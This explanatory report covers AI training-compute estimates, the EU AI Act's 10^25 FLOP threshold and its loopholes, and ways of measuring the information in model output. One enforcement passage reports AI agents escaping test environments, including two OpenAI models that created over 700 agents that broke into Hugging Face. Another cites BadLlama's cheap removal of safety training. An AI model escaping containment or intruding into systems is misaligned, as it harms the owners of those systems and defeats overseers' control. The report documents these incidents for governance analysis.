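| H100-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| FLOP at 30% utilization | 0.9 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 |

The range between the low and high columns is somewhat too wide, since reaching either end would require both the number of chips and the number of days to be near that end of their ranges. However, the table holds utilization fixed, which makes the range narrower. At 50 per cent utilization, the middle estimate would be 3.3 × 10^26.

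Epoch AI's database lists 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, close to the middle column. But the organization's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has only 6.4 × 10^25, less than a third as much. Epoch AI apparently estimated the lower figure from the model's test scores. For this method, it fits a curve of score against compute for each test, using models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the compute on each curve that matches the unknown model's score, and takes the median over all the tests.

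Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25, while the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. An error of a factor of three for GPT-4.5 would therefore not be unusual. The estimate from the hardware seems more credible, because even the low column of the table is above 6.4 × 10^25. Test scores also depend on the quality of the text and the training methods, so a run that used its computing power poorly would look smaller than it was.

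Epoch AI's database gives each entry one of three confidence levels. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Epoch AI mentions GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry because the hardware details came from secondhand reports. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, agrees almost exactly with the total in the 2023 leak, but a factor of 31 in each direction would allow anything from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, a range that would also include GPT-4.5.

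### Missing estimates and the growth of training compute

Epoch AI lists 33 models up to mid-2025 that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gives no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and labels its estimates for only nine of the others as high-precision. Estimating training computation from test scores doesn't work for reasoning models, because they also score higher when they do more computation while answering. The list leaves out another 22 models that may be above 10^25 FLOP.

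The gaps are now among the most capable models. Epoch AI lists eight models that each became the most capable between August 2025 and June 2026, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. None of them appears in its table of training compute. The table's last entry is from September 2025, so of the eight it could have included only GPT-5. But a mid-2026 summary of Epoch AI's findings still lists Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

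The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the run at 246 million H100-hours by scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3, based on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. At the 16-bit peak, those hours could yield at most 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10^26 would require 57 per cent utilization. This is above the usual range, and especially high for a run with so much reinforcement learning. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, or the true total may be lower.

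Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles roughly every five months. A broader set of 428 notable models since 2010 gives a similar rate, which the source page lists as 4.4-fold a year in its opening line and 4.7-fold in its results table, possibly because only one figure was updated. Both the frontier and broader estimates cover only models with known or estimated compute, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

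Epoch AI has also used the second method's formula to break down the growth in computation of the largest runs. From 2018 on, the number of chips in a run grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of the run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Utilization rose by perhaps 10% a year, though data were available for only 22 models. Most of the increase came from using more chips for longer. Runs can't keep getting longer at that rate, because a developer that trained a model for several years would finish with an outdated one.

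The training compute of the most capable models has grown more slowly than that of the largest models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have produced a more than 50-fold increase. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it performed better on many tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to new reinforcement learning methods, which it roughly estimates let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its view, OpenAI did not have enough time or suitable training problems to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

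## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates a presumption in Article 51 that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model has extra safety duties. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times this amount, while training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of it.

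The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial value, set to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. When negotiators agreed on the Act in late 2023, GPT-4 was one of the few models above the threshold, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### From a count to a duty

The Act calls this category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the FLOP count is only evidence of that. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow them unless the EU's Court of Justice decides otherwise. A developer has two weeks to notify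 the Commission once a model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer knows that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects an estimate of the FLOP count before the main training run starts.

The developer can argue in the same notification that the model is weaker than its training computation suggests, for instance with test scores. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold the same way if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the training data, the types of input and output, and the FLOP count.

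Developers in this category must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission also uses a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Its criterion is more than 10^23 FLOP of training computation, together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission chose the figure by estimating how much computation is typically used to train a model with at least a billion parameters, the size mentioned in the Act's preamble. In its eight unnamed examples, size and computation are only loosely related. The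 largest model has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while the smallest has 600 million and took 1.3 × 10^23, which is above it, because its developer used 11 times as much text. The criterion has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP.

### Which operations count

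For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission tells developers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
| Writing private training text with a model, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Training of existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
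| Writing training text that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

Discarded text can account for most of the total. Suppose a model with N parameters generates 100 answers of equal length, and the developer trains it on the best ten. Per token of answer length, generation takes 100 × 2N FLOP and training takes 10 × 6N, so generation accounts for more than three-quarters of the computation. All of it counts towards 10^25, including the computation for the 90 discarded answers. For models outside the systemic-risk category, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as only the operations that contribute directly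 to changing the parameters.

Later work on a model by the same developer counts toward the same total, even after release. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it a year later through reinforcement learning.

Developers can count operations or estimate them from chip time. For Llama 3.1 405B, these methods gave 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively. The Commission's version of the 6ND formula uses the total number of parameters and applies only to dense models. Using it for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, would give a result 33 times too high. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

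The estimate has to be within 30 per cent of the reported figure. Llama's two results would meet this requirement. But a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. Outsiders can't check a reported figure that precisely, since even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates allow for an error of a factor of three. The regulator depends on the developer's own records. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research service, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

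### Modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would mean training on about 5 trillion more tokens. If the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original total, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach these levels.

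The reasoning behind the one-third rule is that a change of this size probably alters the model's risks in ways the original developer could not foresee. Much smaller changes can do that too. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities. The rule spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but when a smaller change creates a new risk, no provider is responsible for it under the Act's rules for models.

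### Enforcement in 2026 and the American thresholds

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the threshold at 10^25 operations, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the amended text. The article also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the office can have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August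 2027 to comply.

The first formal requests for information went out in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) mentions a case in which two OpenAI models created over 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

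According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every breach of containment, any effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since. A FLOP count provides none of this information, but it determined in advance which companies must report to the Commission on such risks.

Two American states use a threshold ten times the European Union's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has the same threshold. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Because California's threshold is part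 of the definition, a developer can't use test scores to argue that a model above it isn't a frontier model, and no agency can designate a model below it. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 are above the states' threshold, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B are above only the European one.

### The case for a first filter, and Hooker's objection

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of such rules. It argues that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but a better initial filter than the alternatives. More computation tends to produce more capable models. A developer knows the approximate total before training starts, whereas capability tests need at least a partly trained model. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its computation to stay under it will usually get a weaker model. Outsiders can also check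 large runs against chips and cloud contracts. Because computation is expensive, the rule mostly exempts small firms.

A compute threshold used as a filter only identifies which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler would base the choice of safety measures on tests and risk assessments, and the EU's procedure largely does the same.

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the threshold will catch the wrong models. In Hooker's view, the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. One of the essay's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the 6ND formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times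 as much as training Llama 3 8B.

The example shows that a ranking by FLOP can be wrong, especially between models of different years. It is weaker evidence against a filter at 10^25, since both models are below that. A model that stayed below the threshold but was among the most dangerous of its time would count against the filter. The three main ways this could happen are better algorithms, distillation, and more computation when the model answers.

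### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used over 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, a model as good as a 10^25 FLOP model of December 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. The plausible range implies a saving of between sixfold and roughly 150-fold over those three years.

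In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models to see how much each had contributed. Their results and estimates from the literature together accounted for a less than 100-fold reduction in the computation needed, while the earlier estimate implied 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest of the reduction came from innovations that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer. By their account, small models have improved much more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests, so it is less worrying that the rule ignores them.

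*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Mertens and colleagues, compared 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and found evidence for both sides. Among the most capable models, differences in training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance, much as Heim and Koessler would expect. Among less capable models, technique mattered a great deal, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

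Whether a fixed threshold becomes too low or too high over time depends on which danger the law is meant to address. If the danger is a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let ever smaller training runs produce that ability. If the danger comes from the most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise with the largest runs. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities follows the second idea, and the European Commission states that the definition doesn't refer to a fixed level. On that reading, the present threshold is getting too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Kumar and Manning, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold defined relative to the largest run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models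 a year.

Hooker also favoured a moving threshold, such as a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the number and add other metrics, so on this point the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. One candidate is effective compute, which is training FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. But it requires an agreed figure for algorithmic progress, and the estimates in the studies above differ widely.

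### Distillation

Under the EU's counting rules, the computation used to train a parent model doesn't count towards the total for a model trained on its answers. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens and trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on them. The new model's total includes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP for generating the text and 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for training on it, but not the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If another company owns the parent model and keeps the model's size secret, the developer has to guess how much computation it took to generate the text.

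Distillation can be very effective. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on a mathematics competition for American school students. The version trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent, and the version trained to imitate the larger R1 model scored 73 per cent. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a similar model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model, which raised its score on the same competition from 27 to 50 per cent. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At normal utilization, this is about 10^19 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the one-third rule would require for this model.

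The usual reply is that a student model seldom surpasses its teacher, so regulators already know about the most capable model. This requires the teacher to be above the threshold, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which is well below it, and R1 was close to the best models of its day. A student may also acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The EU can designate such a model individually. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a general rule instead, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

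Mixture-of-experts models make it easier to stay below the threshold without distillation. A model with 49 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, reaches 10^25 FLOP only after training on about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. With 104 billion active parameters, as in Kimi K3, a model reaches the threshold after 16 trillion tokens.

### Computation at the moment of answering

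In December 2024, the organizers of the ARC-AGI puzzle test ran an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, with two different amounts of computation while answering. It scored 75.7 per cent at the lower setting and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. In a small-scale experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, which raised its competition score from 50 to 57 per cent. In both cases the parameters, and therefore the training total, stayed the same.

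The Act's total covers computation used to improve the model before it goes into use, so it excludes computation used to answer users' questions. The operations a model performs to write a solution therefore count if the solution is private training text for its successor, but not if it is for a customer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats heavy use of computation at the answering stage as one of several possible loopholes, but still defends thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify models for further scrutiny.

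Adding this computation to the training total wouldn't help much. The amount depends on what users ask and how much they pay, so the total could no longer be known when training starts, which is the measure's main advantage. The computation is also spread over many answers. A million tokens from Kimi K3, enough for 100 long attempts at one problem, take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. This is about one fifty-millionth of 10^25, even though those attempts might decide whether the problem gets solved.

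A better remedy is to test models with as much computation as a determined user could afford. The Act's duty to evaluate models allows this, but it covers only models already in the category. The argument for exempting models below the threshold is that extra reasoning builds on what the model learned in training and brings diminishing returns. In the o3 test, 172 times the computation raised the score by 12 percentage points, and the small model's gains levelled off after a few added "Waits". This is somewhat reassuring, but a gain of a few percentage points can matter if it lets a model succeed once at a dangerous task it would otherwise fail.

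### What the threshold compares

Article 51 compares models with other models. The 10^25 figure counts only training operations, so it doesn't measure how fast a model answers or how many operations an answer takes.

Legislators based the threshold on the largest models of the time, not on any measurement of human thought. Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, uses no FLOP count. The number of operations used in training also doesn't measure how much information an answer gives its reader.

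## How much information a language model's answer delivers

Suppose a language model answers a question with 500 tokens of ordinary English, or about 375 words. This answer carries between 0 and 18,000 bits, depending on what the receiver already knows.

A plain text file uses eight bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues found that tokens average from 3.6 characters in a collection of older poetry to 4.8 on web pages. At 4.5 characters per token, the 500-token answer takes up 18,000 bits. Storing each token's identity number instead takes less space. The Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so if all were equally likely, each token would carry log2 128,000, or about 17 bits. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, a token carries only 4 to 5 bits.

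Compression software can be used to check these figures. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), the common program gzip needs 2.58 bits per character of Wikipedia text, while methods based on language models trained on fairly limited hardware need 0.85. Larger models trained on more text compress even better.

| What the receiver has | Bits per token | Bits in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A table of characters | 36 | 18,000 |
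| A list of 128,000 tokens, but no English | 17 | 8,500 |
| gzip, at its rate for Wikipedia | 12 | 5,800 |
| Fluent English (Shannon's estimate) | 4.5 | 2,250 |
| A language model used for compression, at its rate for Wikipedia | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| The exact text already | 0 | 0 |

A reader who knows the answer but not its wording is near the bottom of the table. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia still can't predict whether the reply will begin with "Canberra" or "The capital". The wording gives this reader a few bits of information, but none about Australia.

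### Counting bits with a model's probabilities

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 as the next token and "Sydney" a probability of 0.02. A token with probability p carries −log2 p bits, so "Canberra" carries 0.15 bits for this model and "Sydney" carries 5.6. Cross-entropy is the average of −log2 p over all the tokens in a text, and errors in the model's probabilities make it larger.

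Arithmetic coding uses the model's token probabilities to compress text into a file only slightly longer than the sum of −log2 p over the tokens, in bits. The receiver needs a copy of the model to decompress the file. Developers routinely track the cross-entropy because pre-training consists of adjusting the parameters to lower it.

In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) measured bits per token for 56 open models. One of their test collections has 200,000 samples of books, web pages, computer code and papers, each cut to 1,024 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82 bits per token on it, or about 1,400 bits for 500 tokens. With samples twice as long, the average fell to 2.75 because the model had more preceding text to predict from. The team tested models before their training as assistants, since that training makes them worse at predicting plain text.

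Scheibner and colleagues found that a growing share of tokens becomes almost certain as the preceding text gets longer, so the less predictable tokens carry most of the information.

Language models tend to write more predictable text than humans do. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the output of several models with a large collection of American English, and found that the models' output had lower entropy than either the written or the spoken part of the collection. Training a model as an assistant narrows its choices further. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this with a branching factor, the effective number of options for the next token. A branching factor of 2 would mean one bit per token, or 500 bits for a 500-token answer, for a receiver with the same model and prompt. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that assistants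 have fewer viable next tokens than the models they were trained from. The branching factor of a pre-trained model with no assistant training also drops quickly if its answer is started with a few words in an assistant's style.

The answer would carry no bits for a receiver that could reproduce it. Software usually picks among the likely tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a short starting number, called the seed, into a long series of digits that look random. A receiver with the model, the prompt and the seed could repeat the calculation and get the same 500 tokens.

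### Operations per delivered bit

By the rule of two FLOP per active parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token. For a fluent reader who receives 4.5 bits per token, this comes to

8.1 × 10^11 FLOP ÷ 4.5 bits ≈ 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per bit

If Llama 3.1 8B wrote the same text, it would give the reader the same bits with a fiftieth of the arithmetic. If the 405B model instead wrote ten hidden reasoning tokens for every visible one, it would do 11 times as much arithmetic, and the reader would still receive the same bits.

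| Writer of the same 500 tokens | FLOP for the answer | FLOP per delivered bit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with ten hidden tokens per visible token | 4.5 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^12 |

The ratio of operations to delivered bits varies more than 550-fold for a single text and reader, and it also changes with the text. If the 405B model wrote 10,000 hidden tokens and then answered a yes-or-no question with "yes", it would use 8.1 × 10^15 FLOP to deliver at most about one bit. If it listed truly random three-digit numbers, each a single token, every token would carry almost 10 bits, more than twice as many as in ordinary English, for the same number of operations per token. Neither the number of operations nor the number of delivered bits can therefore be calculated from the other.

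When the model itself is the receiver, the same text delivers less information to a model that does more arithmetic. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2 model used 1.03 billion FLOP per token and needed 3.67 bits per token to encode the mixed text. The largest used 144 billion FLOP and needed 2.52 bits. With 140 times as much arithmetic, it needed 31 per cent fewer bits because it predicted the text better. The average saving was about 0.16 bits per token for each doubling of the arithmetic.

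Yuan and colleagues use this pattern to score efficiency. They take the number of bits a model saves compared with a plain text file, apply a fixed correction, and divide by the logarithm of the model's FLOP per token. The score is nearly constant within a family of models with the same basic design, but it varies across designs. A mixture-of-experts model from the older Qwen1.5 family needed 2.90 bits per token, slightly fewer than a dense model with about the same total number of parameters, while using less than a fifth of the arithmetic.

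### From one answer to a whole service

Artificial Analysis measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 167 tokens per second in 2026, which is about 750 bits per second at 4.5 bits per token. If the model generated ten hidden tokens for each visible one, the average over the whole wait would be only 68 bits per second, although the hardware would be computing at the same rate. The typist in Zheng and Meister's paper delivers about 10 bits per second by the same convention.

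The rate is far higher across a whole service. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through Google's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At 4.5 bits per token, this would be about 2.4 billion bits per second.

That figure overstates the information delivered, because usage totals can include the tokens that customers send to a model. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) notes that the price of a token depends on whether the customer sent it or the model generated it. If we assume that the models generated a tenth of the tokens, the rate would be 240 million bits per second. Some of that would be hidden reasoning, and much of the rest would go to other software.

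Google's API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę. "Nigdy nie sądziłem, że powiem biliard* (2026). All of Google's products together processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about four times the API's volume. No single reader receives such a total, because it combines a huge number of separate answers. It indicates how much text somebody would have to check, while the 750 bits per second describe how fast one answer arrives.

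The small size of text output could be useful in arms-control-style agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how one country could verify that another isn't using a group of chips for a large training run. One proposal is to connect, say, 128 chips closely to each other but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough for the text of answers, but too slow for gradients, the corrections to the parameters that chips must exchange during training.

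If each chip wrote 216 tokens per second, as in OpenZeka's test with 64 users, the group would send about 28,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, this requires a link of roughly 470,000 bits per second. One uncompressed set of gradients for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 16 bits per parameter, is 6.5 × 10^12 bits and would take about 160 days to send over that link. Llama's training needed roughly a million gradient updates. A real link would have to be faster because it must also carry prompts, and developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often. Scher and Thiergart list progress in training across distant sites as one of the main difficulties for verification. The comparison is still sound, because both quantities are bits sent over the same cable.

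### Why a useful answer can contain no new information

By Shannon's measure, none of the arithmetic behind an answer creates information. A basic theorem called the data processing inequality covers any fact W about the world, some data X, and a result Y that a computer derives from X alone:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is the mutual information between two things, the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. Processing data can preserve or lose the information the data holds about the world, but can't add any.

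The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, 89 and 97. No other pair of primes gives this product, so a message naming the two primes carries zero bits for a receiver who already has the number. The receiver could find these primes in a few minutes. The message would also carry zero bits if the number were the product of two 300-digit primes, even though an ordinary computer could take longer to find them than anyone could wait.

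Similarly, a receiver who has the axioms and the statement of a theorem gains zero bits from reading its shortest proof, even if mathematicians searched for that proof for a century. The axioms and the statement already determine the proof, because a computer with unlimited time could list all possible proofs in order of length until it reached one that established the theorem.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes a receiver with unlimited time and computing power. That assumption is sensible for finding the limits of a telephone line but poor for judging whether an answer helped somebody.

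### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited receiver with one who can use only a certain set of prediction methods, V. The set might contain every calculation that finishes within a given time, or every neural network of a given design. For a message X and a question whose right answer is Y, they define

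I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The first term, H_V(Y), is the lowest average of −log2 p that any method in V can achieve without the message, where p is the probability the method assigns to the right answer. The second term is the lowest average that any method in V can achieve with the message. The difference is the usable information, which is the number of bits by which the message reduces this receiver's uncertainty about the answer. If V contains every possible method, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

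Suppose an army intercepts an encrypted order that says either "attack" or "retreat", with equal probability. In Shannon's theory, the message carries one bit of information about the plan, because a codebreaker with unlimited time could read it. But an officer who can't break the code would still give each option a probability of one half, so the message gives the officer no usable information. When a computer decrypts the order, the officer learns the plan, so the computation has created one bit of usable information without changing the Shannon information.

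Usable information also depends on direction, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same both ways. A receiver given two large primes can easily predict their product, but the product may be almost useless for predicting the primes.

This measure is also practical to estimate from samples. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error, provided that the set V isn't too rich. Shannon's information, by contrast, is notoriously hard to estimate for complex data such as images. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this measure as a common scale for different comparisons. A version for individual messages can be negative, when a model would have predicted the right answer better by ignoring the message.

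A proof gives a mathematician who can follow it usable information about whether the theorem is true, but it gives little or none to a reader who can't. Researchers can measure the usable bits in an answer for another model but only roughly estimate them for a person, because nobody can list the prediction methods available to a human reader.

### Epiplexity

Measuring usable information requires choosing a question first. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, whatever the question. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning method fit into a short program, so by Shannon's measure the games contained hardly any new information. Yet the trained network stores megabytes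 of information and plays better than any human.

Their definition splits a description of the data into two parts. One is a program P that predicts the data, and the other is the extra bits needed to recover the data exactly from those predictions. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, the observer uses the one with the smallest total:

length of P + average of −log2 P(X)

The length of this best program is the epiplexity, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. Random digits need only a very short program ("all digits are equally likely"), but their time-bounded entropy is high. An endlessly repeated pattern has little of either, and English text has a good deal of both.

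Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. The team applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict the output of rule 15, which contained almost nothing to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked random, and kept improving throughout training on rule 54, whose output mixed randomness and structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so this is good evidence that the amount of computation behind some data doesn't determine how much a model can learn from it.

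The order of the data also matters. The team trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final position first. Shannon's information is the same in both orders, but putting the final position first made the records harder to predict. It also raised their epiplexity, apparently because the models had to learn more about chess to work out how the position arose. Models trained this way were later better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at chess puzzles.

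In the experiments, the time limit T is a number of FLOP, calculated as 6ND for training plus two per parameter for each token the finished model processes. Epiplexity measures, in bits, what an observer can learn within that limit, so it involves both operations and bits without dividing one by the other. With natural data, an observer with a larger limit usually finds more structure and less apparent randomness.

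Epiplexity is hard to measure precisely. A quick estimate adds up how far the model's −log2 p during training exceeded its final level, which gives roughly the number of bits the model absorbed. A stricter method, in which one model learns from text that another generates, takes 2 to 10 times as long. The quick estimate is typically several times higher than the stricter one, but both tend to rank data sets in a similar order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both methods take too much computation to steer a model's training directly.

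By the stricter method, web text had more epiplexity than chess records, which had more than small images, even though the images contained the most information in total. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable pixel detail. These values describe data sets with billions of tokens, and epiplexity is of little use for rating a single 500-token answer.

### Truth, relevance and consequence

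Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn nothing relevant to a particular task from data with high epiplexity. Simpler bit counts also don't measure relevance. The 500-token answer delivers about 2,250 bits to a fluent reader, while 500 random three-digit numbers would deliver about 5,000 bits without answering any question.

False statements can also carry more bits than true ones. In the example about Australia's capital, "Sydney" carries 37 times as many bits as "Canberra" because the model assigns it a lower probability. Usable information is closer to what a reader wants, since it counts only the bits that help predict the right answer to a chosen question. But measuring it requires knowing the right answers, and people often consult a model because they don't know them.

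The number of bits in an answer does not depend on the consequences of acting on it. If an AI agent has to approve or reject a bank transfer and both decisions are equally likely, its decision carries one bit of information, whether the transfer is for $10 or $10 million.

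## Ten bits per second: measuring human behavior

Psychologists have measured human performance in bits since the early 1950s. Caltech biologists Zheng and Meister reviewed this work in the journal Neuron in December 2024 and concluded that people perceive, act and think at about 10 bits per second. Someone working at that rate selects one of about 1,000 equally likely outcomes every second, because 2^10 is 1,024.

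This rate of ten bits per second is a person's behavioral throughput, the amount of information their actions or answers convey each second by selecting among a task's possible outcomes. A low rate doesn't mean that the person did little computation, because a person, like a computer, can do a lot of computation to produce a small output.

### Counting the outcomes of a task

In principle, an observer could film many separate seconds of somebody's life, sort the clips into different actions and calculate the entropy. The result would depend on how finely the observer sorted them. For example, the observer could describe the path of a hand scratching a toe to the nearest centimeter or the nearest micrometer, and the finer description takes more bits.

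A task settles which differences count. If a typist presses A instead of B, the text changes. If the typist presses A after 92 milliseconds instead of 91, it doesn't, so Zheng and Meister treat that difference as noise. They define the information in the actions A as

I = H(A) − H(A | C)

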